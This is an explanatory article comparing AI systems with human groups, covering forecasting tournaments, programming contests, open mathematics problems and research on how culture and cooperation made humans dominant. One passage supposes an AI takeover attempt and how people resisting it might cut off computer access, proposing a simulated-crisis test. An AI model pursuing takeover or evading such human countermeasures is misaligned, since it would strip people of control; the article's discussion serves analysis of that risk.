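Research contains all of these kinds of work. *Kill Chaos with Kindness* (2022), a study of personality in teams, gives proving a theorem as an example of a disjunctive task. An AI slightly better than the best mathematician could therefore outperform the whole field on some theorems. Searching for a new drug is more like making many tries, where a large group can beat a better individual. Clinical trials require additive work, as well as waiting that faster thinking does not shorten. An AI better than every individual scientist would probably outperform whole fields first in mathematics and other theoretical work, and later in fields that depend on large experiments.

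War is harder to classify because it combines different kinds of task. *Grounded Predictions of Teamwork as a One-Shot Game* (2024) uses several anti-missile batteries firing at one missile as an example of a disjunctive task, since only one shot has to hit. If each battery has an independent 50% chance, three of them stop the missile 87.5% of the time and beat a single, better battery with an 80% chance. But their chances may not be independent, since a decoy that fools one battery may fool them all. Transporting supplies is mostly additive. If Arbital is right that strategy can barely be divided among people, an AI that planned better than the best general might plan better than the whole general staff. But a campaign can fail if either the plan or the supplies fail, so the AI's advantage in planning might not decide the war.

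In politics, how people's efforts combine depends largely on the rules. An election adds up votes, and an AI that understands policy better than any voter has no vote. A treaty that every country must ratify is conjunctive, because the least willing country can block it. A committee that forecasts the effects of a new tax might average its members' views or follow its best economist. An AI that beats each member would be more likely to beat the committee if the committee follows its best economist.

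The committee example applies more generally. Fortuna and Bertalanič note that Steiner's types describe how a group combines its members' contributions, and are not fixed properties of a task. People could therefore respond to a very capable AI by reorganising, for instance by dividing up a problem they used to leave to one expert. The numbers in the examples above are only illustrations. It would be hard to measure how strongly generals' errors correlate, or how much of a research programme must be done in sequence, and small changes in these values can reverse the result. Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) write in *The Task Space* that the specific conditions under which groups do better than people working independently "remain unclear". Research on this question mostly involves small teams, whereas armies, governments and scientific fields are thousands of times larger.

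## What contests between AI systems and groups of people have shown

These formulas depend on numbers that nobody knows for most real groups. A more direct approach is to test an AI system against a group, but few people have done this. Even a tournament with hundreds of human entrants compares the AI with one person at a time, unless the organisers combine the entrants' answers through discussion, a vote, an average or a division of labour.

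### Games against a group

In the best-known early contest, a person played the role that an AI would play today. Garry Kasparov played a game of chess in 1999 against the World, a crowd that had a day to vote on each move and played the most popular choice. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and later said he had never put so much effort into any other game. Although the crowd lost, it therefore played far better than most of its members could have.

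In May 2017, AlphaGo beat a smaller and much stronger group, a team of five leading Chinese professionals who discussed their moves. In the same week it also won all three of its games against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. These results support Arbital's claim that combining players hardly increases Go ability. But the team played only one game, and the match didn't test what a larger part of the Go world could do with more than a few hours to think.

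### Forecasting against individuals and crowds

Forecasting provides better evidence than games, because individuals, crowds and AI systems can all answer the same questions and be scored for accuracy once the outcomes are known. In increasing order of difficulty, an AI might beat individual forecasters, the combined forecast of a large crowd, or the combined forecast of the best forecasters.

AI systems have beaten strong individuals in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament run by a website where people forecast events such as elections and oil prices. An AI won the Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and it beat the systems of four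 startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. In the spring Cup, the best AI had come third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported in July, while the summer Cup was still running, that Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning it.

The Cup ranks entrants one by one, so this result compares AI with individual people. Luck also matters a great deal in a tournament of about fifty questions. Only two of the ten best humans in spring were in the top ten again partway through the summer. The human entrants also may not be the world's best. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI startup Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches.

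The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI models with its Community Prediction, a median of all users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. If this median were a user, it would have ranked among the site's ten best forecasters in every two-year period since 2016. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could pass the Community Prediction by April. By May they were close to it but had not passed it, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's research.

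Those models were general-purpose and were given a standard prompt and news summaries. Specialised forecasting systems do better. The same summary estimates that good additional software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. The best specialised systems had therefore probably passed the crowd's median by the time one of them won the Cup, although the Cup ranking does not test this.

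### Forecasting against the best forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people who consistently do well in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a test called ForecastBench to compare AI systems with the median answers of 39 superforecasters, who answered a set of questions in July 2024. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test, reported that the best models did only about as well as the median of the general public's forecasts. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025) still ranked superforecasters ahead of every model.

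In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from the superforecasters in accuracy. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model turn their reasoning into a final answer. Its p-value was 0.41, which means that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to one side about 41% of the time. The values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these differences is statistically significant, but that does not prove that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

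The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update compared one AI with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. This comparison is useful for judging collective capability because a median is usually more accurate than any one member, though one reader complained that this made it unfair. An AI that matches the median of 39 superforecasters is probably more accurate than most of them individually.

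However, the group was not working at its best. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The company says that discussion is an essential part of its method and that experiments have found teams to be more accurate than individuals. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the objection is a good one because ForecastBench tests the median of the superforecasters' separate judgements, not what they could achieve as a team.

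The superforecasters also answered their questions two years before the newest AI systems answered theirs. To compare the two, the institute has to adjust for the difficulty of each set of questions, and it acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026.

Metaculus runs a test that avoids both problems. In each season of its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answer the same new questions as the AI systems. They have three days for each question, can see one another's forecasts and can discuss them in comments. The AIs, or bots, cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten bots that do best on a separate set of questions and combines each side's forecasts, usually by taking the median. For a yes-or-no question where the answer turns out to be yes,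 the bots' score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well. If the bots gave an event a 70% chance, the Pros gave it 80%, and it happened, the bots would score about −13. The table combines figures from Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* with newer ones from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

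| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant Pro win? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. At −0.26, the difference is about 0.3%. This is the strongest evidence that AI systems can match a group of top forecasters, because the people could work together and answered the same questions at the same time as the bots. However, the Pros were still slightly ahead, and there were too few questions to rule out a modest advantage for either side. In spring, the 95% confidence interval, based on 99 questions, was −4.87 to 2.37.

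In spring, nine of the ten Pros did better than every bot, and in summer four still did. The bots as a team therefore drew level with the Pro team before any single bot had overtaken the best Pros. This may be partly because combining a few good bots improved their results. Metaculus found that the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team in spring, compared with −1.25 for the ten-bot team. Larger teams, which added many weaker bots, did worse, and all 274 bots together scored −12.08 in summer.

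Accuracy also doesn't measure how many questions a forecaster can answer. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week. The startup FutureSearch provides one in ten minutes for a few dollars. An AI that only matches the Pros' accuracy could therefore produce far more forecasts.

### When an AI can see the crowd's answer

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and both the AI systems and the people are given the crowd's current forecast. For example, if a contract pays one dollar when an event happens, a price of 36 cents suggests a probability of about 36%. An AI can score well on these questions by copying the price. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

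In an independent analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated how much forecasters add to these prices. The scores below are for market questions, and a perfect forecaster would score 100.

| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 50.0 |
| ForecastBench's standard models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
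| Median of the superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The standard models did badly without the market price, which is unsurprising because they have no access to current news. Even with the price, they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests, since a few forecasters will look good by chance. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters did significantly better than the market if each is tested alone, which may be reasonable because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

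ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that AI can beat the market's crowd, and the evidence that it can beat superforecasters is no stronger. A system that starts from the crowd's estimate is also hard to call independent of the crowd, because it still needs human forecasters to set the price and so has not replaced them.

Some people who bet with AI systems have nevertheless made money from prediction markets. The Hindustan Times article reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, while FutureSearch's portfolio of $100,000 had grown by 6% since June. Unlike a forecaster on ForecastBench, a bettor can ignore the questions where the price looks right. An AI could find a few hundred badly priced contracts every week, which few people would have time to do, and still not improve on the market price for most questions. Successful bettors are also more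 likely than unsuccessful ones to tell journalists about their results.

### Where forecasting parity may stop

AI systems could be passing the level of the best human groups, or they could be approaching the limit of what anyone can predict. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt that superintelligence is near, predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think people are already close to the best possible accuracy on such questions because so much depends on chance, which is Grace's point about headroom applied to forecasting. A tie is consistent with either possibility, so the next few seasons should provide much better evidence than the results so far.

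Most of the questions also cover only the next few months, while governments and companies often need to know about the next few years. They also need to know what would happen if they chose one policy over another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for it thought AI was still worse at these questions than top superforecasters. An AI could therefore match the best forecasters on tournament questions while giving worse advice about which policy to adopt.

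Forecasters, including the Pros, now use language models for research, so the Pro team's results do not measure how well the same people would do without AI. In one experiment with 991 participants, access to an AI assistant made people's forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

### Programming teams

In the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems on one shared computer. OpenAI's system solved all 12, while the best team solved 11. According to Google DeepMind, whose own system solved 10, there was one problem that no student team solved. OpenAI's system therefore solved more problems than all the teams would have solved by pooling their answers.

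This is a stronger result than beating the winning team, but it depends on the contest's rules. The students might have solved the last problem with another day, or if teams had been allowed to discuss it with one another. An AI can also work on all 12 problems at once, which three people with one computer can't. The contest shows that an AI can outperform small expert teams on short, well-defined problems with answers that a computer can check. Software companies rarely get such problems. Their programmers also have to find out what customers want and maintain code that others wrote years earlier.

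### Problems that no one had solved

An AI that solves a problem nobody has solved before, like Grace's level 10 problem, has outperformed everyone who tried. Unlike a contest against a few opponents, such a solution can be evidence about a whole field, because anyone in the field could have published one.

The strength of this evidence depends on how many people had seriously tried to solve the problem. Suppose any expert who spends a month on a problem has a 20% chance of solving it. If three experts try independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.8³, or about 51%, so an AI that then solves the problem may be no better than the next expert would have been. If 50 experts try, the chance that they all fail is only about 0.001%, so if they did all fail, the problem is almost certainly harder than the 20% figure assumes. An AI that then solved it would probably have some ability the experts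 lacked, though it might just have had a lucky idea.

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, some famous and others little studied. In September 2026, Epoch AI tested AI on 68 that were still open, and the AI solved two within a fixed budget. In those two cases it succeeded where everyone who had worked on the problem had failed, but the 66 failures show that such successes were far from routine at that cost. News reports give a different impression because they usually cover the successes. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, for instance, mentions that AI models have recently solved century-old mathematics problems. A problem's age is some evidence that it is difficult, but it doesn't show how many people worked on it.

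A problem listed as unsolved may also have been solved already. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had found the solutions in papers that mathematicians had already published. Finding them was useful, and it shows that the model could search published mathematics better than the people who listed the problems as unsolved, but not that it could outperform everyone who had contributed to that work.

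Even real solutions to open problems give a one-sided comparison. Humanity has not solved any of these problems, so they can show where an AI does better than mathematicians but not where it does worse. An AI that solved all 68 Erdős problems might still fail at many others that mathematicians solved long ago. A comparison with the whole field would have to count both the open problems the AI solves and the already solved problems it fails.

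Cryptography could provide a more demanding test. Modern encryption relies on mathematical problems that many experts have tried to solve and that governments and criminals have strong reasons to crack. By December 2026, AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged organisations to upgrade their systems immediately, but it and two other US agencies also said that recent advances in AI posed no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. The details are secret, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the discoveries were or how much of the work people did.

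Anthropic separately reported in the same week that an unreleased version of its model Claude had found a new approach to some of the mathematics behind two newer encryption standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Free Press Journal's *NSA Urges Faster Shift To Post-Quantum Cryptography Amid AI-Driven Encryption Concerns* reports that outside experts said a practical attack was still far away. One of them, Christopher Peikert, said Anthropic had found no better attack on the standards themselves. The AI had apparently found something specialists had missed, but it had not solved the problem that the encryption depends on.

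### Research and large projects

Researchers have to decide which experiments to run and what the results mean, as well as solve clearly stated problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents can do this by giving them the research questions of two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the outcome was similar.

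The agents did not match their opponent, a small research team. However, two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors may prefer their own way of answering a question. Reviewers who did not know which papers came from people would provide better evidence. Still, the study suggests that an AI can be capable of doing a project's technical work without being able to lead the project well.

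In 2026, AI agents directed by one engineer took 11 days to rewrite Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, on a different technical foundation. The project gives a more favourable picture of AI, suggesting that one person using it can now do some work that would otherwise occupy a whole team. But it was not a contest, because no human team did the same job for comparison. The agents could also follow the original program's behaviour, which people had spent years working out. They did not have to invent Bun or persuade anyone to use it.

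METR's time horizons measure AI against individual skilled people rather than teams, so they don't show how close AI is to replacing organisations. METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI. The time horizon is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. A time horizon of 16 hours means that the AI has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take one skilled person two working days, not that the AI works for 16 hours.

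Time horizons therefore can't be converted into the size of an organisation. If 100 employees each spend 1,000 hours on a project, it takes 100,000 hours of work, but one person couldn't complete it in 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. The employees have different skills and have to coordinate. An AI with a time horizon of two days might still do most of the project if people could divide it into two-day tasks and check each result. Without those checks, an AI with a 50% chance of success on each task would complete a chain of ten only about once in 1,000 attempts (0.5^10).

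METR's current tasks are also too short to test the best systems. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (2026) calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Longer tasks would show whether an AI could do a month of one person's work, but comparing an AI with organisations would need a different kind of test.

### Tests that nobody has run

No public contest has set AI systems against a large organisation with the same goal, budget and deadline. In such a contest, an AI-run team and a pharmaceutical company could each try to develop a drug for the same disease. This would be expensive and slow, and the AI-run team would need laboratories and permission to use them. An easier test would be for an AI and a department of 50 people to each build and maintain the same software product for a year, with real customers judging the results.

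Researchers could also test how an AI's advantage changes as the group grows by giving the same difficult problem to one expert and to teams of ten, 100 and 1,000, and comparing each with an AI. If the larger teams kept improving, an AI that beat the single expert might be far from beating the whole field. If teams stopped improving at ten people, the gap between one expert and the whole field would be much smaller for that kind of problem. The Pro team in FutureEval always has ten members, so its results do not show the effect of group size.

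In most of these contests, the people also can't interfere with the AI. Forecasting an election doesn't change its outcome, and the difficulty of a mathematics problem is fixed. People trying to stop an AI takeover could change their plans, cut off access to computers or recruit other AI systems. In games such as Go, the opponent does react, but only within fixed rules. A more realistic test would be a long simulated crisis, with hundreds of officials and their usual AI tools on one side and AI systems alone on the other.

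## What made humans dominant: evidence on culture and cooperation

Because there are so few direct tests, people on all sides of the debate argue from how humans came to dominate other species. Step 1 of the original inference is that humans dominate because of their intelligence. Researchers who study human evolution disagree about whether that is right.

Between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, some humans left Africa as tropical foragers. Their descendants reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and by 5,000 years ago people occupied virtually every land habitat except Antarctica and some islands. Genetic change played only a small part in this spread. People adapted mostly by changing what they made and did.

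Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue in *The cultural niche* that people could do this because they learn from one another, so each generation starts with what earlier ones worked out. They accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, reasoning about causes and understanding other minds. But they don't think anyone is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one of these habitats. Henrich made the same case to general readers in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*.

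### Explorers who starved where others lived well

One such habitat is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Winter temperatures average between −25 °C and −35 °C, and there are no trees to burn. The Netsilik, the Inuit who live there, wore layers of caribou skin collected in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They lit and heated their snow houses with stone lamps that burned seal fat. To catch a seal, a hunter opened one of its breathing holes in the ice and smelled it to check that the seal still used it. He felt the shape of the chamber below with a curved piece of antler and tethered a bit of down over the opening. Then he stood still in the dark, sometimes for hours, until an arriving seal moved the down.

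In 1846, ice trapped two British ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was an experienced Arctic traveller, and his expedition had a large library and enough food for three years. When the food ran short, the men tried to escape on foot and all died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived on the island for centuries, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen arrived in 1903 and spent two winters there. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived.

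Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough, since Franklin's men were as intelligent as the Netsilik and had two years to use that intelligence. But the comparison is flawed as an experiment, because Franklin had 129 men to feed in a place that supported only small groups of skilled hunters, while Amundsen had six companions. Lead from the tinned food may also have weakened Franklin's crew.

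The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland provide a better comparison, because the same people lived in the same place with and without certain knowledge. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so no examples were left to copy. The survivors remembered the tools but could not recreate them. For about 40 years they could not hunt caribou and caught few of the plentiful fish in their streams, and their population shrank. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population grew again.

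### Copying without understanding

People often do not know why their techniques work, as they usually would if they had prospered mainly by reasoning. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, which people remove by extensive soaking and toasting. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* points out that even amounts too small to taste do serious harm over time. Someone who shortened the process and judged the result by its taste could therefore poison their family without noticing. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which reduces their risk of poisoning, but they give quite different explanations for the rule.

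Experiments show the same habit in young children. When an adult opens a puzzle box and includes some pointless steps, children copy them all, even those they could see are unnecessary. Chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless steps, which is more efficient with the box but would be dangerous with manioc. Boyd and colleagues accept that people who copy what they don't understand will also copy false beliefs and harmful customs.

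Copying doesn't necessarily make a population better adapted. Suppose a technique that suits the present environment gives its user a benefit of 10, but the effort of working it out reduces that by 2, to 8. The first people to copy it get the full 10, so copying spreads. But environments change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of them end up with techniques that suited the past. Copying stops spreading once its average benefit has fallen to 8, and people are then no better off on average than they were before anyone copied.

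Culture therefore has to do more than save people the trouble of learning. Boyd and colleagues suggest that it is more useful when people work things out for themselves if that is easy and copy others if it is hard. Copying also lets improvements build up. A hunter who starts with his father's bow only has to adjust a good design, which is much easier than inventing one, and his children can start from the adjusted bow. Finally, people can improve a design without inventing anything, by combining what they copy from different people. A hunter who copies the shape of his bow from the best bowyer in his community and the sinew lashing from the best hunter in the next one may end up with a better bow than anyone had before.

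### What young children do that apes do not

The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* is the claim that humans differ from other apes mainly in their skills for learning from and with others. The psychologist Esther Herrmann and her colleagues tested it in 2007 by giving the same tasks to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or using a stick to reach food. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching someone demonstrate it.

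On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees succeeded about 68% of the time, and the orangutans about 59%. On the social tasks, the children succeeded about 74% of the time, and both kinds of ape only about a third of the time. If humans simply had greater general intelligence, the children should have outperformed the apes on both kinds of task.

However, humans gave the demonstrations and cues, which may have made the social tasks harder for the apes. The children were also younger than the apes and had most of their mental development ahead of them. Equal scores at age two and a half therefore do not show that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about physical objects, and adult humans clearly reason better about some. The result does suggest that social skills develop first and that children may then use them to acquire many of their other abilities.

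A 2012 experiment by Lewis Dean and colleagues tested whether groups could build on what their members discovered. The methods review *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* calls it a key study of its kind. The researchers gave a puzzle box to groups of preschool children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. Sliding a door released a modest reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further and released a better one, and turning a dial as well released the best.

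Of 33 chimpanzees, one reached the third stage after 30 hours with the box, and four others reached the second. No capuchin reached the third stage in 53 hours. The children had two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups, at least two children reached that stage. They taught one another, imitated one another and shared their rewards, and the children who experienced more of this got further. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* reports that the monkeys and chimpanzees did not show such behaviour. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture depends on a package of abilities, including teaching, imitation, spoken instruction and a willingness to help. Their experiment can't show which of these abilities matters most, and one of them, language, is also central to the rival explanation of human success.

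Apes also hold on to old methods. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes experiments in which researchers trained chimpanzees to get food from a box by a laborious method, then let them watch another chimpanzee use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched. After the researchers made the old method much less efficient, most of the chimpanzees that watched a skilled companion did switch, so they could learn the new method but had not bothered to. In *Cognitive flexibility supports the development of cumulative cultural learning in children*, Davis, Rawlings and colleagues (2022) gave a similar choice to 167 children aged three to five, and most of those who had first learned the inefficient method switched. A population that rarely replaces working methods will accumulate improvements slowly, however clever its members are.

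### How a population can lose its skills

The Polar Inuit lost their tools suddenly, after an epidemic. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) tries to explain how people could also lose skills gradually, without an epidemic, because too few of them were learning from one another.

His example is Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and barbed fishing spears. The Tasmanians' ancestors also had more. At one site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools and fish bones then disappear from the record. Some archaeologists doubt that the Tasmanians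 ever fished, and think seals ate the fish whose bones were found.

In Henrich's model, N people learn a skill, such as making nets, and all of them try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. A typical learner falls short of that person by an amount α. But learners make different mistakes and try different things, so their results are spread out by an amount β, and a few surpass the person they copied. Henrich describes the results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. Its average lies 0.577β above the typical result, and the best of N learners is on average β × ln N better than the group's average. The new generation's average is therefore the old average, plus the old expert's lead of β ln N, minus α, plus 0.577β. This gives

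change in average skill per generation = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

The first term pulls skill down because copying is imperfect. The second pushes it up because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, whom everybody then copies. Skill declines if N falls below

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. When the ratio is 7, the threshold is about 616 people. The table gives the change in average skill per generation for three skills, with β set to 1.

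| People learning from one another | Easy skill (α/β = 5) | Hard skill (α/β = 7) | Harder skill (α/β = 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | +3.87 | +1.87 | +0.87 |
| 800 | +2.26 | +0.26 | −0.74 |
| 400 | +1.57 | −0.43 | −1.43 |
| Threshold N* | 83 | 616 | 1,674 |

When the number of learners falls from 4,000 to 800, progress slows in the first two skills and reverses in the third. Henrich estimates that Tasmania, with a population of about 4,000, had 800 to 1,000 learners for a given skill. Both figures exclude children and the sex that did not practise the skill, and the lower one also excludes old people. If stone tools were easier to learn to make, the model also explains why they improved slightly in Tasmania while other tools disappeared.

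Some archaeologists argue instead that the Tasmanians gave up tools they no longer needed in their cool, maritime climate. Henrich answers by comparing the Tasmanians with the foragers of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who ate similar food in a colder climate. The Fuegians had bows, nets, sewn canoes and several kinds of barbed spear, and making one of their arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. Tierra del Fuego had at least twice as many people as Tasmania, and they were in contact with larger groups to the north.

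### Whether larger populations have more complex tools

The most direct test of the model is to compare societies of different sizes. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the types of fishing tool that ten island societies in Oceania used when Europeans first described them. Larger populations tended to have more types. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. There were exceptions, such as Tikopia, where 1,500 people had 22 types, more than the 19 used by the 8,000 people of the Trobriand Islands. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar relationship among 40 small societies that produced their own food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in how many food-getting tools they had and 39% of the variation in the number of parts.

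Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) think, in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, that such findings are the exception. They looked for studies that tested population size together with at least one other possible cause, such as the risk of running out of food. Of the eight they found, two, including Kline and Boyd's, supported the link and six did not. In four of those six, only environmental risk was related to the complexity of tools. They add that larger societies tend to have more specialists, such as blacksmiths, who can practise one difficult craft for years. Specialisation could produce the same pattern without the process in Henrich's model, and neither supporting study checked for it.

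Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the Tasmanian evidence. They accept that the Tasmanians stopped making only one kind of artefact, bone points, which required little more than breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Afterwards the Tasmanians still made woven baskets, waterproof shelters and bark canoes, which are all harder to make. Vaesen and colleagues call the canoes seaworthy, while Henrich describes them as crude rafts that women pulled along by swimming alongside.

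Critics also note that in most small societies studied, children learn mainly from their parents. If everyone copied only a parent, or only the most common practice, population size would have no effect. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, answers that the original model already covered this. If people copy the best person only a fraction p of the time and their parents otherwise, the change in skill is p times as large, but the threshold stays the same unless p is zero, in which case it disappears. The reply cites evidence that people commonly learn first from their parents and then from anyone who does visibly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters.

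Henrich and colleagues also object that most of the six unfavourable studies counted everyone in a society instead of everyone who shares information. A group of 500 that trades and marries with its neighbours may draw on the skills of thousands. The objection is reasonable, and contact between groups was part of Henrich's argument from the beginning. But it makes the theory much harder to refute, because nobody can count how many people past foragers learned from.

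Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because researchers can set the size of the group. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had people play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or 16. The players first watched demonstrations of how to make a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, and could later learn from one another's attempts. Larger groups lost less of what they had seen and were more likely to improve on it and to keep both techniques in use. *Complexity and technological evolution* notes that the experiment tests whether groups can maintain a complex technique, not whether techniques become more complex over time.

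An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. According to *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (2019), flight distances improved over the generations when each participant could learn from one earlier participant, but not when they could learn from two or four. The larger groups produced better planes to copy, but participants seem to have struggled to keep track of so many designs. Henrich's model assumes that learners can find and study the best example without effort. Even the group that improved did about as well as people who practised alone, so the experiment may have been too short or easy for culture to matter.

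*Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) found that population size matters much less in such models if complexity is defined, as the economist Herbert Simon defined it, by how strongly a thing's parts depend on one another. Population size is therefore probably one influence among several, and its strength is unknown. The broader case for culture doesn't depend on population size, since the Polar Inuit could not rebuild their kayaks, whatever the reason.

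### Cooperation beyond the family

In Henrich's model, N includes only people willing to let others learn from them. Most animals that cooperate closely do so with relatives, which is easy to explain in evolutionary terms because relatives share genes. Humans also hunt, trade, fight and raise children with unrelated people.

Cooperation between unrelated people lasts only if they return favours. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), lists some of the mental abilities this requires. People have to recognise individuals, remember what each one did and judge whether it was fair. Gratitude, anger and guilt motivate them to reward those who help and punish those who cheat, and they learn through gossip about people they have not dealt with.

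Knowledge is especially easy to share because the giver still has it afterwards. A hunter who tells others where to find seals can still find them himself, unlike one who gives away meat and has less left. Pinker therefore thinks language made cooperation more valuable, since it gave people something they could trade with little loss to themselves.

Today's hunter-gatherers live in camps with many unrelated people and often move between camps, so someone with a good idea can pass it on well beyond their own family, and people from different camps can combine what they know. *The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) argues that this kind of society came first and that many of the abilities behind culture evolved within it. The paper also describes a "social ratchet", in which people specialise in different tasks and can't easily go back to doing everything themselves.

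Cooperation also gives people power directly. Twenty hunters who all know the same things can spread out and drive a herd towards a cliff, which none of them could do alone. Culture and cooperation are therefore separate advantages, although each helps the other. Ants cooperate on a huge scale but learn very little from one another, which suggests that cooperation without much culture can make a species successful but not versatile.

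### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there were no convincing examples of animals gradually building up complex behaviour that individuals could not learn on their own. Some researchers went further and argued that apes can't copy know-how at all. On this view, an ape that seems to copy a technique has only had its attention drawn to the right place or object and has reinvented the technique itself.

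van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia. They gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that released peanuts. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball inside, and push it shut. In three months, not one of them worked this out, though they wanted the peanuts enough to break the lid off twice. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her for 39 two-hour sessions.

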